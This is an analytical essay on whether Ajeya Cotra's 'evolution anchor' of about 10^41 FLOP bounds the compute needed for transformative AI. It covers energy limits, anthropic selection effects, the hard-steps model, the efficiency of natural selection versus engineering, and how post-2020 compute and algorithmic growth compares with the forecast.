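The published ceilings for the body and the brain are both too low by a factor of roughly three to four million. The similar size of the two gaps suggests that a single reduction in the energy supply caused both, but the draft doesn't explain it. The overview in the accompanying spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, gives the formula as the energy supply divided by the energy needed for one FLOP and mentions no reduction.

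Erdil's deduction for energy that has no part in evolution would account for only two or three of the missing six and a half orders of magnitude. His deduction for inefficient physical systems could account for the rest, but including it would count the same inefficiency twice, because the energy a human body uses per FLOP already reflects it.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about ten hours a week for two months on this work in 2023, and warned when they posted the draft that it might not be fully fact-checked. Their idea is still useful with different inputs. At Winfield's rates, living things have captured about 1.5 × 10^30 joules since the first neurons. If bodies as efficient as a human's had used all of that energy, it would have been enough for about 2 × 10^43 FLOP. This is 200 times Cotra's estimate, so it gives no reason to lower her figure.

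It does make her figure look physically possible. At human efficiency, 10^25 FLOP/s would take 8 × 10^11 watts, or about 26 exajoules a year, which is a little under 1% of the energy that plants and other organisms capture. Worm bodies may well be less efficient than human ones, which would raise the share. All these figures depend on the estimate of the brain's computation, and Ahuja and Schmidt note that Carlsmith's report mentions values from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

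### What evolution did and what a simulation would cost

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two quantities that Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish: the computation that took place while human intelligence evolved, and the computation needed to simulate that process. A computer needs a great deal of arithmetic to predict a river's flow, even though the river does no arithmetic itself. Cotra's 10^41 and Erdil's 10^45 are estimates of the computation that took place. The molecular figure of 10^60 is the computation needed for a simulation, although meanderingmoose presents it as computation done by evolution.

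Simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself, so a computer with Earth's entire energy supply might still be unable to simulate Earth. Erdil's limit therefore can't serve as an upper bound on the compute needed to rerun evolution.

Some biological activity is hard to place on either side. A participant in the discussion of Sempere's post pointed out that simple organisms solve complicated problems without neurons, through chemical processes spread over many cells, and that immune systems do the same in larger animals. In a separate online exchange, someone expected cells reading genes to involve far more computation than all brains. That could easily be true, but a simulation would need to include such processes only where they affect which brains survive. The same person noted that the interiors of rocks change little and resemble one another, so a simulation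 could reuse most of the computation for them.

An upper bound on the compute engineers need should include simulating the environment, because evolution took place in a physical world that they would have to simulate. They could, however, choose the world that takes the least compute and still works. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to describe such a world and gave up. Limiting its detail to what human senses can detect would omit microorganisms, which strongly influenced human evolution. A smaller planet would hold fewer organisms and so produce fewer mutations. Skipping the periods when little happened would require knowing which ones they were.

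They also had a more basic reason to stop. The evolution anchor is persuasive because evolution actually produced intelligence. Once researchers replace Earth with a simpler world, they are relying on their own judgement that it has what intelligence needs, and it might not produce intelligence at all. A faithful copy of Earth would avoid this problem but would take far too much compute.

The next table applies some of these totals to a person who accepts only the evolution anchor. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of 10^41, 10^47 and 10^60 FLOP, plus the assumption that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the environment as much as the compute needed for training. This added assumption favours the higher probabilities.

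| What the total includes | FLOP | Chance that it is affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | 10^41 | about 45% |
| Neurons, with 10^10 FLOP/s for each square metre of Earth | 1.4 × 10^41 | about 43% |
| All computation that Earth's energy allowed, by Erdil's estimate | 10^45 | about 17% |
| Neurons, with a graphics card for each worm | 10^48 | about 6% |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 10^60 | close to 0 |

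The atom count is not a serious estimate of the compute needed to rerun evolution, but the estimate of one graphics card per worm is harder to dismiss, because nobody has shown how much of the physical world natural selection needed. Neurons may account for most of the necessary computation or for less than a millionth of it. Anyone who uses 10^41 FLOP as a ceiling therefore has to argue that engineers can either simplify the environment drastically or search much more efficiently than natural selection did.

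## Whether evolution on Earth was lucky

The second premise of the argument for an upper bound is that the computation behind human intelligence would probably produce it again. Earth's one success is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the inhabitants of any planet where intelligence evolved will find a success in their own past, however rare such planets are. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^20, and that the animals on each planet perform 10^41 FLOP. Evolution then uses an average of about 10^61 FLOP per intelligent species, twenty orders of magnitude more than the inhabitants of the one successful planet would calculate from their own history.

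The physicist Carter (1983) explains this kind of selection effect in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* with the example of a barn that is losing grain. Mice and rats are equally suspect, so the owner sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for rats, the catch is almost no evidence about which animal is taking the grain.

Some products of evolution don't raise this problem. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. People could exist on a planet without sonar, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, Earth probably wouldn't have it. Its presence is therefore evidence that evolving it isn't that hard.

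### Two assumptions about observers

People disagree about how much anyone can infer from existing at all. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading positions with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room number is between 1 and 10.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% are. When she learns that she is in one of those rooms, she should therefore be about 99% confident of heads. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that she should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. She should then think tails a hundred times likelier than heads before seeing her room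 number, and the two equally likely afterwards.

The two assumptions give very different results for evolution. Suppose two hypotheses initially seem equally plausible, that intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life and that it evolves on one in 10^20. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the odds stay even, because all observers would find that they had evolved whichever hypothesis was true. Under SIA, the first hypothesis becomes 10^19 times likelier than the second, because it implies many more observers.

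SIA therefore appears to support the second premise with almost no evidence from biology, which is also the main reason to distrust it. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone who accepts SIA and gives even a tiny probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. Even under SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. An advanced civilisation could simulate huge numbers of observers, so a universe with a few civilisations per galaxy might contain nearly as many observers as one with a civilisation around every star. That rarity is negligible next to 10^20, but it could still add several orders of magnitude to Cotra's total.

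### What octopuses, crows and elephants show

People who accept only SSA need evidence that is unaffected by the selection effect. Observers must find that intelligence evolved at least once among their ancestors, but they need not find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life.

Several animal lineages on Earth evolved sophisticated cognitive abilities separately from ours. Octopuses, which share a tiny wormlike ancestor with humans, evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Betty, a captive crow, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, have a sense of number and pass the mirror test, in which an animal must recognise its own reflection.

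If getting from simple nervous systems to this level took extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for it to have happened several times on one planet. A participant in the online discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* concluded that evolving a neuron may have been the hard part. That would help the evolution anchor, because its count starts at the first neurons.

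Shulman and Bostrom are more careful, because the evidence leaves room for luck both before and after the evolution of octopus-level intelligence. The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, and it may have had some obscure feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to extend. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins and some regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had. Computational models already predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, but they may be missing some subtle feature that matters.

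There may also have been a very unlikely step between crows and people. Animal brains might use methods that work up to a point but cannot be developed further, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a basis for anything else. No second species has reached the human level, but this is only weak evidence that the last stretch is difficult, because the first species to get there may usually prevent a second. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions.

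### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution provides separate evidence. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared much earlier. He thought the most likely explanation was that it is much longer, so that most planets never produce intelligence and the few that do tend to produce it late.

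In his model, the delay comes from a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. The alignment researcher Mark Xu uses two locks to show why the times such steps took don't reveal which was harder. One lock takes between 0 and 20 seconds to pick, with every time equally likely, and the other between 0 and 1,000 seconds. If we count only the attempts in which both locks opened in under 20 seconds, each lock took 10 seconds on average.

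On a planet, the steps must all happen before the same deadline. If both locks have to open within 20 seconds, the successful attempts average 6.7 seconds for each lock, with 6.7 seconds left over. In general, n hard steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 intervals of equal average length, including the one that remains after the last step. Earth has a billion habitable years left out of about 5.6 billion, which suggests four or five hard steps.

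The estimate is rough. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as t^n, so if all n are completed within the period, the chance that the last one falls in the first 80% of it is 0.8^n. That is 41% for four steps, 21% for seven and 7% for twelve. Shulman and Bostrom consider more than seven unlikely. Carter originally allowed only one or two, because he assumed Earth would stay habitable for ten billion years.

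None of this shows how hard the steps were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) calculated how well different waiting times fit the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. As the waiting times go to infinity, the fit levels off instead of falling to zero. The fossil record therefore can't rule out arbitrarily hard steps, and estimates of their difficulty depend heavily on prior beliefs. Starting from a very broad range of possible waiting times, they concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

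### More planets or more time

Erdil, who calculated an energy limit of 10^45 FLOP for evolution, worried that luck could make any such figure useless. If evolution on Earth had only a small chance of producing intelligence, the obvious correction is to divide the figure by that chance. But in an infinite universe, intelligence arises somewhere even if the chance is one in 10^1000, so the correction has no upper limit.

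A commenter replied that many short searches are far less likely to succeed than one long search of the same total length. Suppose intelligence takes two steps, each with an expected waiting time of 100 planetary lifetimes. One planet has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing both in a single lifetime. With a hundred such planets, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5%, because each has to start from the beginning. A single planet that lasted a hundred lifetimes would have a 26% chance, because it would keep the first step while waiting for the second. Engineers running a simulation could also save their progress, provided they could recognise it.

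Erdil agreed, but replied that even a correction that grows very slowly with the number of planets becomes unlimited if there are infinitely many planets. He needed an independent estimate of how rare intelligence is, and took one from Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which spread visibly through space. In that model, such civilisations start roughly a billion light years apart. A cube with sides of that length contains about 10^20 planets, so he estimated that each planet has a one in 10^20 chance of producing one over roughly ten billion years.

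The correction then follows from the growth rule. With N hard steps, running evolution k times longer multiplies the chance of success by k^N. Raising a chance of one in 10^20 to roughly even odds requires

k^N = 10^20, so k = 10^(20/N).

Erdil used ten steps, which gives a factor of 100. The table shows the result of applying the formula to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. It also shows the probability that someone who accepts only the evolution anchor would assign to that much compute being affordable by 2100. The assumptions about prices and spending are the same as before.

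| Hard steps | Extra time needed | Corrected total (FLOP) | Chance that it is affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 | about 30% |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2 × 10^44 | about 21% |
| 4 | 100,000 times | 10^46 | about 13% |
| 3 | 5 million times | 5 × 10^47 | about 7% |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 | about 2% |
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 | close to 0 |

The formula is approximate because the growth rule holds only while the chance is small. For ten equally hard steps, an exact calculation gives a factor of about 210 for even odds.

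A more serious problem is that the formula holds only if the steps are about equally hard, which is the most favourable case. Suppose nine of the ten steps each have a one in ten chance per planetary lifetime and the tenth has a one in 10^11 chance. The total is still one in 10^20, but now evolution has to run about 10^11 times longer, because nearly all the time is spent waiting for the tenth step. We can't tell from the timing whether this is the case, for the reason Xu's locks illustrate.

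The correction also depends on when the hard steps occurred. Most of the usual candidates, such as the origin of life, came before the first neurons, and engineers don't have to repeat them. If hard steps are about a billion years apart on average, the 600 million years since then have room for perhaps one. If the improbability is spread evenly over ten steps, the correction for that one step is a factor of roughly 100, much as Erdil calculated. The correction ranges from none, if the origin of life accounts for all the improbability, to the full 10^20, if the step after neurons appeared does.

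The limit of 10^20 is only as reliable as Hanson's model, which assumes that humans could see grabby civilisations if there were any nearby. Some of the improbability may also lie in the steps between reaching the human level and spreading through space, and those steps don't increase the compute needed to rerun evolution as far as humans.

### Whether the last step was too quick to be hard

Humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, while a hard step usually takes about a billion years in a successful history. Xu concludes from this that scaling up an ape's brain probably involved no hard step. Erdil considered the same argument and thought it might remove the problem of luck if most of what makes intelligence general arose in those few million years, but he was unsure.

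Shulman and Bostrom make the weaker claim that there was at most one hard step in this period, and the model supports only that. With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the chance that the last two fall within six million years of each other is about half a percent. For a single hard step at the very end, the relevant time is how long the step took to occur after it became possible, not how long the change itself lasted. If the change became possible only with the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, the wait was improbably short. If it had been possible since complex animals appeared, about 500 million years ago, the wait was unremarkable, since the chance of one no longer than that is about 37%.

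In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the origin of humans as an unlikely step.

Disasters make short intervals harder to interpret. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended the model to include disasters that can undo a step. A lineage then has to get through the vulnerable stages before the next disaster, so on successful planets hard steps can occur quickly or in clusters. Earlier estimates may therefore have counted too few hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom had considered the same problem and expected its effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, since a longer history also gives evolution more chances.

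### The 2025 challenge to hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may not have been any hard steps at all, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025. They examine five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are on average 840 million years apart. Mills and colleagues accept that this fits Carter's model well but argue that an event can be unique without being improbable.

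Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. For example, the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, and only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice. The first lineage to take a step can also crowd out later ones, or change the environment so that no other lineage can repeat it.

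Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to slow changes in Earth's surface conditions. People can live permanently only with more than about half of today's oxygen. The atmosphere did not stay above that level until about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of its history. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they allow that the rise of oxygen may itself have been unlikely.

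Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a blog post that he updated when the final paper came out. He grants that any single step might have waited for the right environment. But without hard steps, he argues, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the intervals between steps to be similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. He also doesn't think the proposal explains why the universe looks empty. For that it would need what he calls a "try-once" step, in which a system settles permanently into one state, usually the wrong one.

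Try-once steps would be a problem for Erdil's correction, because a planet that fails one cannot succeed by running for longer. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, for example, that early nervous systems may have come in several types, only a few of which could lead to human-level intelligence, and that the first to appear may have taken over. If a suitable type came first on one planet in a million, a rerun of evolution would need about a million fresh starts, and we could not tell this from the dates of fossils. Engineers could abandon the bad starts early, but only if they could recognise them.

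Watson also defends the model but accepts that the environment caused long delays. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis began perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and more than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and the changes that allowed large animals. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of such delays lowers his best estimate from four hard steps to two or three. If the overall chance of intelligence stays at one in 10^20, having fewer steps means each must be less likely, and Erdil's factor rises from 100,000 with four steps to about 5 million with three or 10^10 with two.

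If Mills and colleagues are right, the correction mostly disappears. Engineers would not have to wait for oxygen, and they could copy any rare feature of Earth that helped, so the second premise would probably hold.

Telescopes may help decide between the two accounts. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find a planet with an oxygen-rich atmosphere like Earth's, while Mills and colleagues expect such atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding them would show that photosynthesis is easy to evolve, but that doesn't matter for building AI. Mills and colleagues also expect signs of technology to be common if there are no hard steps, and finding those would be much better evidence about how easily brains evolve.

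## Whether engineers need as much computation as natural selection

Even if Cotra's count is complete and intelligence evolves reliably, 10^41 FLOP is enough only if engineers search for intelligent designs at least as efficiently as natural selection did. This third premise means that g, the efficiency ratio in the earlier formula for the compute required, is at least 1. If simulating each worm's surroundings on a graphics card multiplies the total by 10^7, and accounting for luck multiplies it by another 100, g has to be at least a billion for 10^41 FLOP to be enough.

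### Where natural selection wasted computation

Cotra names two ways natural selection wastes computation. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals the habitat can feed, not on how many an efficient search would need. Survival in the wild is also a noisy test, because a clever animal can starve in a bad winter. Engineers could build environments that test exactly the behaviour they want.

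The saving from smaller populations is hard to estimate. A population a thousand times smaller takes a thousandth of the computation per generation, but it also produces a thousandth as many new mutations. If the search spends most of its time waiting for rare useful mutations, the total hardly changes. The saving is much larger if useful mutations are common and the slow part is spreading them. By the formula Yudkowsky used, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 920 generations to spread through a million animals and about 3,200 to spread through 10^21. The larger population uses 10^15 times as much computation per generation and still adopts the improvement more slowly. (Real worms belong to many separate populations, so this exaggerates the waste.)

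The effect of noise is easier to estimate. Most mutations that give a 3% advantage die out by chance. If the standard deviation of an animal's number of offspring equals the mean, detecting a 3% advantage takes roughly (1/0.03)^2, or 1,100, trials. A test with a tenth of that standard deviation needs only about 11. Less noisy tests could therefore reduce the number of trials by a factor of 100, if engineers know what to test for.

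The way developers train neural networks probably matters more than either of these. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the parameters at once. Each trial in natural selection provides much less information, essentially how many descendants an animal leaves. For a network with a billion parameters, a search that tried random changes would need roughly a billion trials to provide as much information as one gradient, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. But gradient descent works only if people supply a suitable network and a measure of error that responds to small changes. Cotra treats the evolution anchor as a world in which gradient descent works badly, for instance because training keeps getting stuck far from a good design.

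She also argues from existing systems. Training models to recognise objects and control movement took vastly less compute than evolving those abilities did, even though animals were under strong pressure to do both well. AlphaStar's training took less computation than one second of evolution. If developers searched no better than natural selection, it should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. A jellyfish can do things that AlphaStar can't, such as feed itself, but it's hard to believe that a program that beats nearly everyone at StarCraft II is no more capable.

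Other comparisons between technology and nature favour nature. Cotra, citing a brief study by Christiano, reports that human artefacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. If engineers were also 10,000 times worse at finding designs, the requirement would be 10^45 FLOP. However, manufacturing something is a different task from designing it. A body can grow kidneys with few resources because natural selection spent hundreds of millions of years on the design, whereas engineers developed dialysis machines within decades. The manufacturing figures are therefore more relevant to the lifetime anchor than to the evolution anchor.

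Cotra estimated that artificial designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, though her forecast uses a penalty of only one. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Scott Alexander's blog, raised another problem with these comparisons, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. He pointed out that most of them would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they can't be measuring the algorithms of 2020.

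The objection also applies to the evolution anchor. The forecast starts reducing the total in 2020, although nothing in the count of worms is tied to that year. Starting in 2000, with the same halving every two years, would have brought the total down to about 10^38 FLOP by 2020.

Cotra gave a 10% probability that researchers would need more computation than the evolution anchor. She thought 25% could be defensible but did not see how anyone would defend 50%. A training run of 10^41 FLOP would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable in 2020 and could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those that existed then. She doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail. Lin's worry about the space of brain designs is an argument for a probability of about 50%, regardless of the size of the run.

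### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky agrees that engineers can do better than natural selection, but he argues that the two use computation so differently that knowing the total for one is almost no help in estimating the other. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have forecast human-level AI for the year computers could first draw 20 watts. Computation is more closely related to intelligence than electric power is, but Yudkowsky thinks the inference fails for the same reason. Natural selection finds things by blind trial, whereas an engineer who understands a problem can skip most of the trials, and nobody can say in advance how many.

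Yudkowsky reluctantly suggested a comparison of his own. According to *Bio Anchors*, a copy of Alexander's 2022 essay on the dispute, he thought that Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training, and that the proper anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution represents blind chance, and childhood represents an intelligent learner that gets as much as it can from its experience. Cotra's figures are 10^41 FLOP for evolution and 10^24 for childhood. That range of seventeen orders of magnitude includes nearly all of her distribution, so it is no basis for disagreeing with her about dates, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that it was.

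Karnofsky answered that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report does not make, since Cotra never claimed that developers would follow the path of evolution. Under his reply, a commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that evolution and human research are two paths through a space of possible designs, and that anyone using one to predict the other must show that they are related. Karnofsky replied that evolution was a minor part of the report and served mainly as an upper bound. It can be reasonable to guess that one process needs no more compute than another, even if the two are very different.

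That guess depends on a reason to think the difference favours engineers, and Yudkowsky provides one. If insight lets researchers skip most of natural selection's trials, then g is far above 1 and the third premise is true. The commenter more or less conceded this, saying that Yudkowsky would probably accept the total as an upper bound if somebody could calculate it in enough detail, but would consider it too large to affect timelines. The remaining dispute is whether such a loose bound should change anyone's mind. The commenter said the report had not changed his views at all, because he had already drawn his conclusions from GPT-3, but the bound could greatly change the views of people who thought general intelligence might need far more than 10^41 FLOP.

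Another participant thought the two paths were closely related because researchers study the brain and partly copy it. But someone who copies a finished design doesn't have to repeat the search that produced it. Copying the brain makes evolution's total computation less relevant, but it makes the brain's own computation relevant, which supports the lifetime and neural-network anchors.

The same participant disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, arguing that it ignores the energy needed to send signals along wires. Resolving this dispute either way would not settle the third premise, because the dispute is about the energy needed to run a brain, not the computation needed to find its design.

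### Who designs the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues against treating AI development as an evolutionary search. Natural selection worked on genomes, which specify how a brain learns, and each brain then did the learning. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves and leave only details to automated search. Training would then correspond to the learning a brain does in one lifetime, and no step would correspond to the hundreds of millions of years of selection.

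By Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, so her estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution equals 10^17 such lifetimes. If researchers wrote a suitable algorithm and needed a thousand lifetimes of computation to adjust it, they would use only 10^27 FLOP. However, they may need many failed attempts to find that algorithm, and a large-scale search might do better than they can. But researchers do most of the work of finding an algorithm by thinking and running small experiments, so the computation in evolution's failed attempts is a poor guide to the computation in theirs.

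Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a related argument by counting how often each process updates what it has learned. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^9 updates.

Natural selection makes one update per generation. Even if culture retains only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope concludes that evolution is a very bad reference class for AI training, because developers do not train AIs through an outer search like natural selection.

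His ratio is rough because he treats an update to one brain and a change in a whole population's genes as equally informative. It also doesn't include the time needed to build something that can learn like a brain. Natural selection had to do that before culture could begin, and the evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation that took.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, kept Cotra's framework but cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. This change has little effect by itself. If the other seven percentage points go to the anchors that require less compute, in proportion to their weights, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 rises from 78% to about 81%. The weighted average of the anchors' medians, taken on a log scale, falls by a little over half an order of magnitude. Effective compute would grow by that much in about a year,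 even at the rate Cotra expected.

Hobbhahn's other criticisms mattered more. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had expected, though he had two more years of data. Astral Codex Ten reports that he also thought the model was overconfident, because it used single values for the rates of progress in algorithms and computing prices instead of distributions that could change over time.

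### What happened after 2020

By 2026 Cotra's headline date looked too late. In a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains the error with figures from John Crox, who in 2025 compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. The forecasts had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

According to Epoch AI's data, real compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms improved by a factor of 3.0. Real compute alone therefore grew as fast as effective compute was forecast to grow. Algorithms were forecast to improve by about 30% a year, which leaves a factor of about 2.8 for real compute. About three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from underestimating progress in algorithms.

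If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3.0 a year, that compute halves in under eight months, compared with 16 months in the AlexNet study that Cotra started from. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, while frontier AI still had plenty of room for improvement.

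Cotra's report mentions Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) as well as the AlexNet study, so a defence of Cotra on Astral Codex Ten isn't quite right that the AlexNet study was the only attempt to measure algorithmic progress at the time. Grace's study predates most of the deep learning boom and mostly covers other kinds of software. Christiano thought its results fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months, so it would not have prevented the error.

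Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute in 2030 is about 6 × 10^33 FLOP, which is between the medians of Cotra's genome and medium-horizon anchors and seven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Cotra had already moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Alexander gives no later date from her, but he expects that she has moved her median earlier since.

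Alexander thinks the choice of anchors hardly mattered. He says the highest and lowest cancel out, so using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days would barely change the forecast. Cotra's table supports this, since the weighted average of her six medians is within a tenth of an order of magnitude of the medium-horizon median. Dropping only the evolution anchor lowers the average by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, which is less than ten months of growth at the rate Crox reports.

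One critic replied that absurd hypotheses aren't excused because they cancel out. If an economist's forecast looks sensible only because an absurd boom balances an absurd collapse, people should doubt the rest of the economist's reasoning. The critic took the worms as a sign that the method was unrealistic, but Cotra included them to estimate how much computation natural selection used, and she gave the result a low weight because she didn't think engineers would need that much. The critic's stronger point is that an average is only as good as the hypotheses it includes, and a list of biological quantities may not include the right one.

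The replies also dispute how well Yudkowsky's critique has held up. Alexander credits him with expecting AI before 2050, since either deep learning would succeed early or people would invent something better. But Alexander thinks progress has mostly followed the smooth trends Cotra relied on, without the kind of shift in methods that Yudkowsky predicted. Yudkowsky answered that such a shift did happen around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. This reasoning uses computation while a model runs, but Cotra's framework counts only the computation used in training.

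A commenter defended her on this point, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than paying people to do the work, so it gives a one-time gain that is small next to the many orders of magnitude by which training compute has grown. Another reader thought forecasters should spend less effort on dates, because people before the Industrial Revolution would have learned more by asking what it would look like and which industries would change first.

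### Seventeen years or thirty-one

Faster growth seems to bring the evolution anchor within reach. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, which is 17.5 orders of magnitude below 10^41. With constant growth the time needed is

17.5 / log10(3.6) ≈ 31 years, or 17.5 / log10(10.7) ≈ 17 years.

The largest project would therefore reach 10^41 FLOP of effective compute in about 2051 at the slower rate and about 2037 at the faster one.

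But Cotra's model limits spending, the fall in computing prices and the gains from better algorithms, according to Epoch AI's summary, so it doesn't assume constant growth. Without these limits, seventeen years of growth at 3.6-fold a year would take real compute to about 9 × 10^32 FLOP. At the prices Cotra expected for 2037, that training run would cost nearly $80 trillion, almost four times what the United States produced in 2020.

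The limits also leave the largest project in 2100 with about a fifth of the computation required at the anchor's median, and reaching them sooner wouldn't close that gap. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the requirement would fall to its floor of 10^36 FLOP around 2031 instead of 2053. The evolution anchor would then give a higher probability for 2050, but the chance of a project having enough computation by 2100 would still be about 45%.

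The data do give some reason to doubt the limits on algorithmic progress. Cotra allowed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors only two orders of magnitude of progress in the whole century, and at a factor of three a year, researchers would have reached that limit by early 2024. If the limit for the evolution anchor should be seven orders of magnitude instead of five, the chance of affording it by 2100 rises to about 60%, again assuming a symmetric distribution. But Epoch AI measured progress in language models, which may not carry over to a search as inefficient as natural selection.

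The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the report amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. With enough hardware growth, even something as absurd as simulating the evolution of animals becomes affordable. Alexander disagrees because he expects AGI to arrive before hardware growth breaks down. He may be right about the forecast as a whole, but the complaint fits the evolution anchor well, because that anchor needs nearly everything that hardware, spending and algorithms can provide. Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that the high-end milestones would probably become affordable this century if models kept growing and becoming more efficient at the report's rates.

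### Current systems on the scale

Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to published estimates. If the compute used in the largest training run grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach between 2 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. Comparing Grok 4 with Cotra's anchors requires adjusting for five years of algorithmic progress, which at a factor of three a year gives about 10^29 FLOP of effective compute.

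The table converts these amounts into the time that all the animals in Cotra's count, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would take to perform them.

| Amount of computation | FLOP | Time for Cotra's animals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.03 seconds |
| Grok 4, training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 17 minutes |
| Grok 4, effective compute | 10^29 | about 3 hours |
| Short-horizon anchor | 10^31 | 12 days |
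| Medium-horizon anchor | 3 × 10^34 | about 100 years |
| Long-horizon anchor | 10^38 | about 300,000 years |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | about 300 million years |

Grok 4's effective compute is above the median of the lifetime anchor, but two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor and twelve below the evolution anchor. The conversion to effective compute is rough, because an improvement that saves compute on language may save less on other abilities.

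Measurements of what these systems can do have improved since 2020. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Early in 2026 Alexander wrote that models were progressing through tasks of several hours and were about to reach tasks of a day. In May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours, or about two working days. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so models may be able to complete longer ones.

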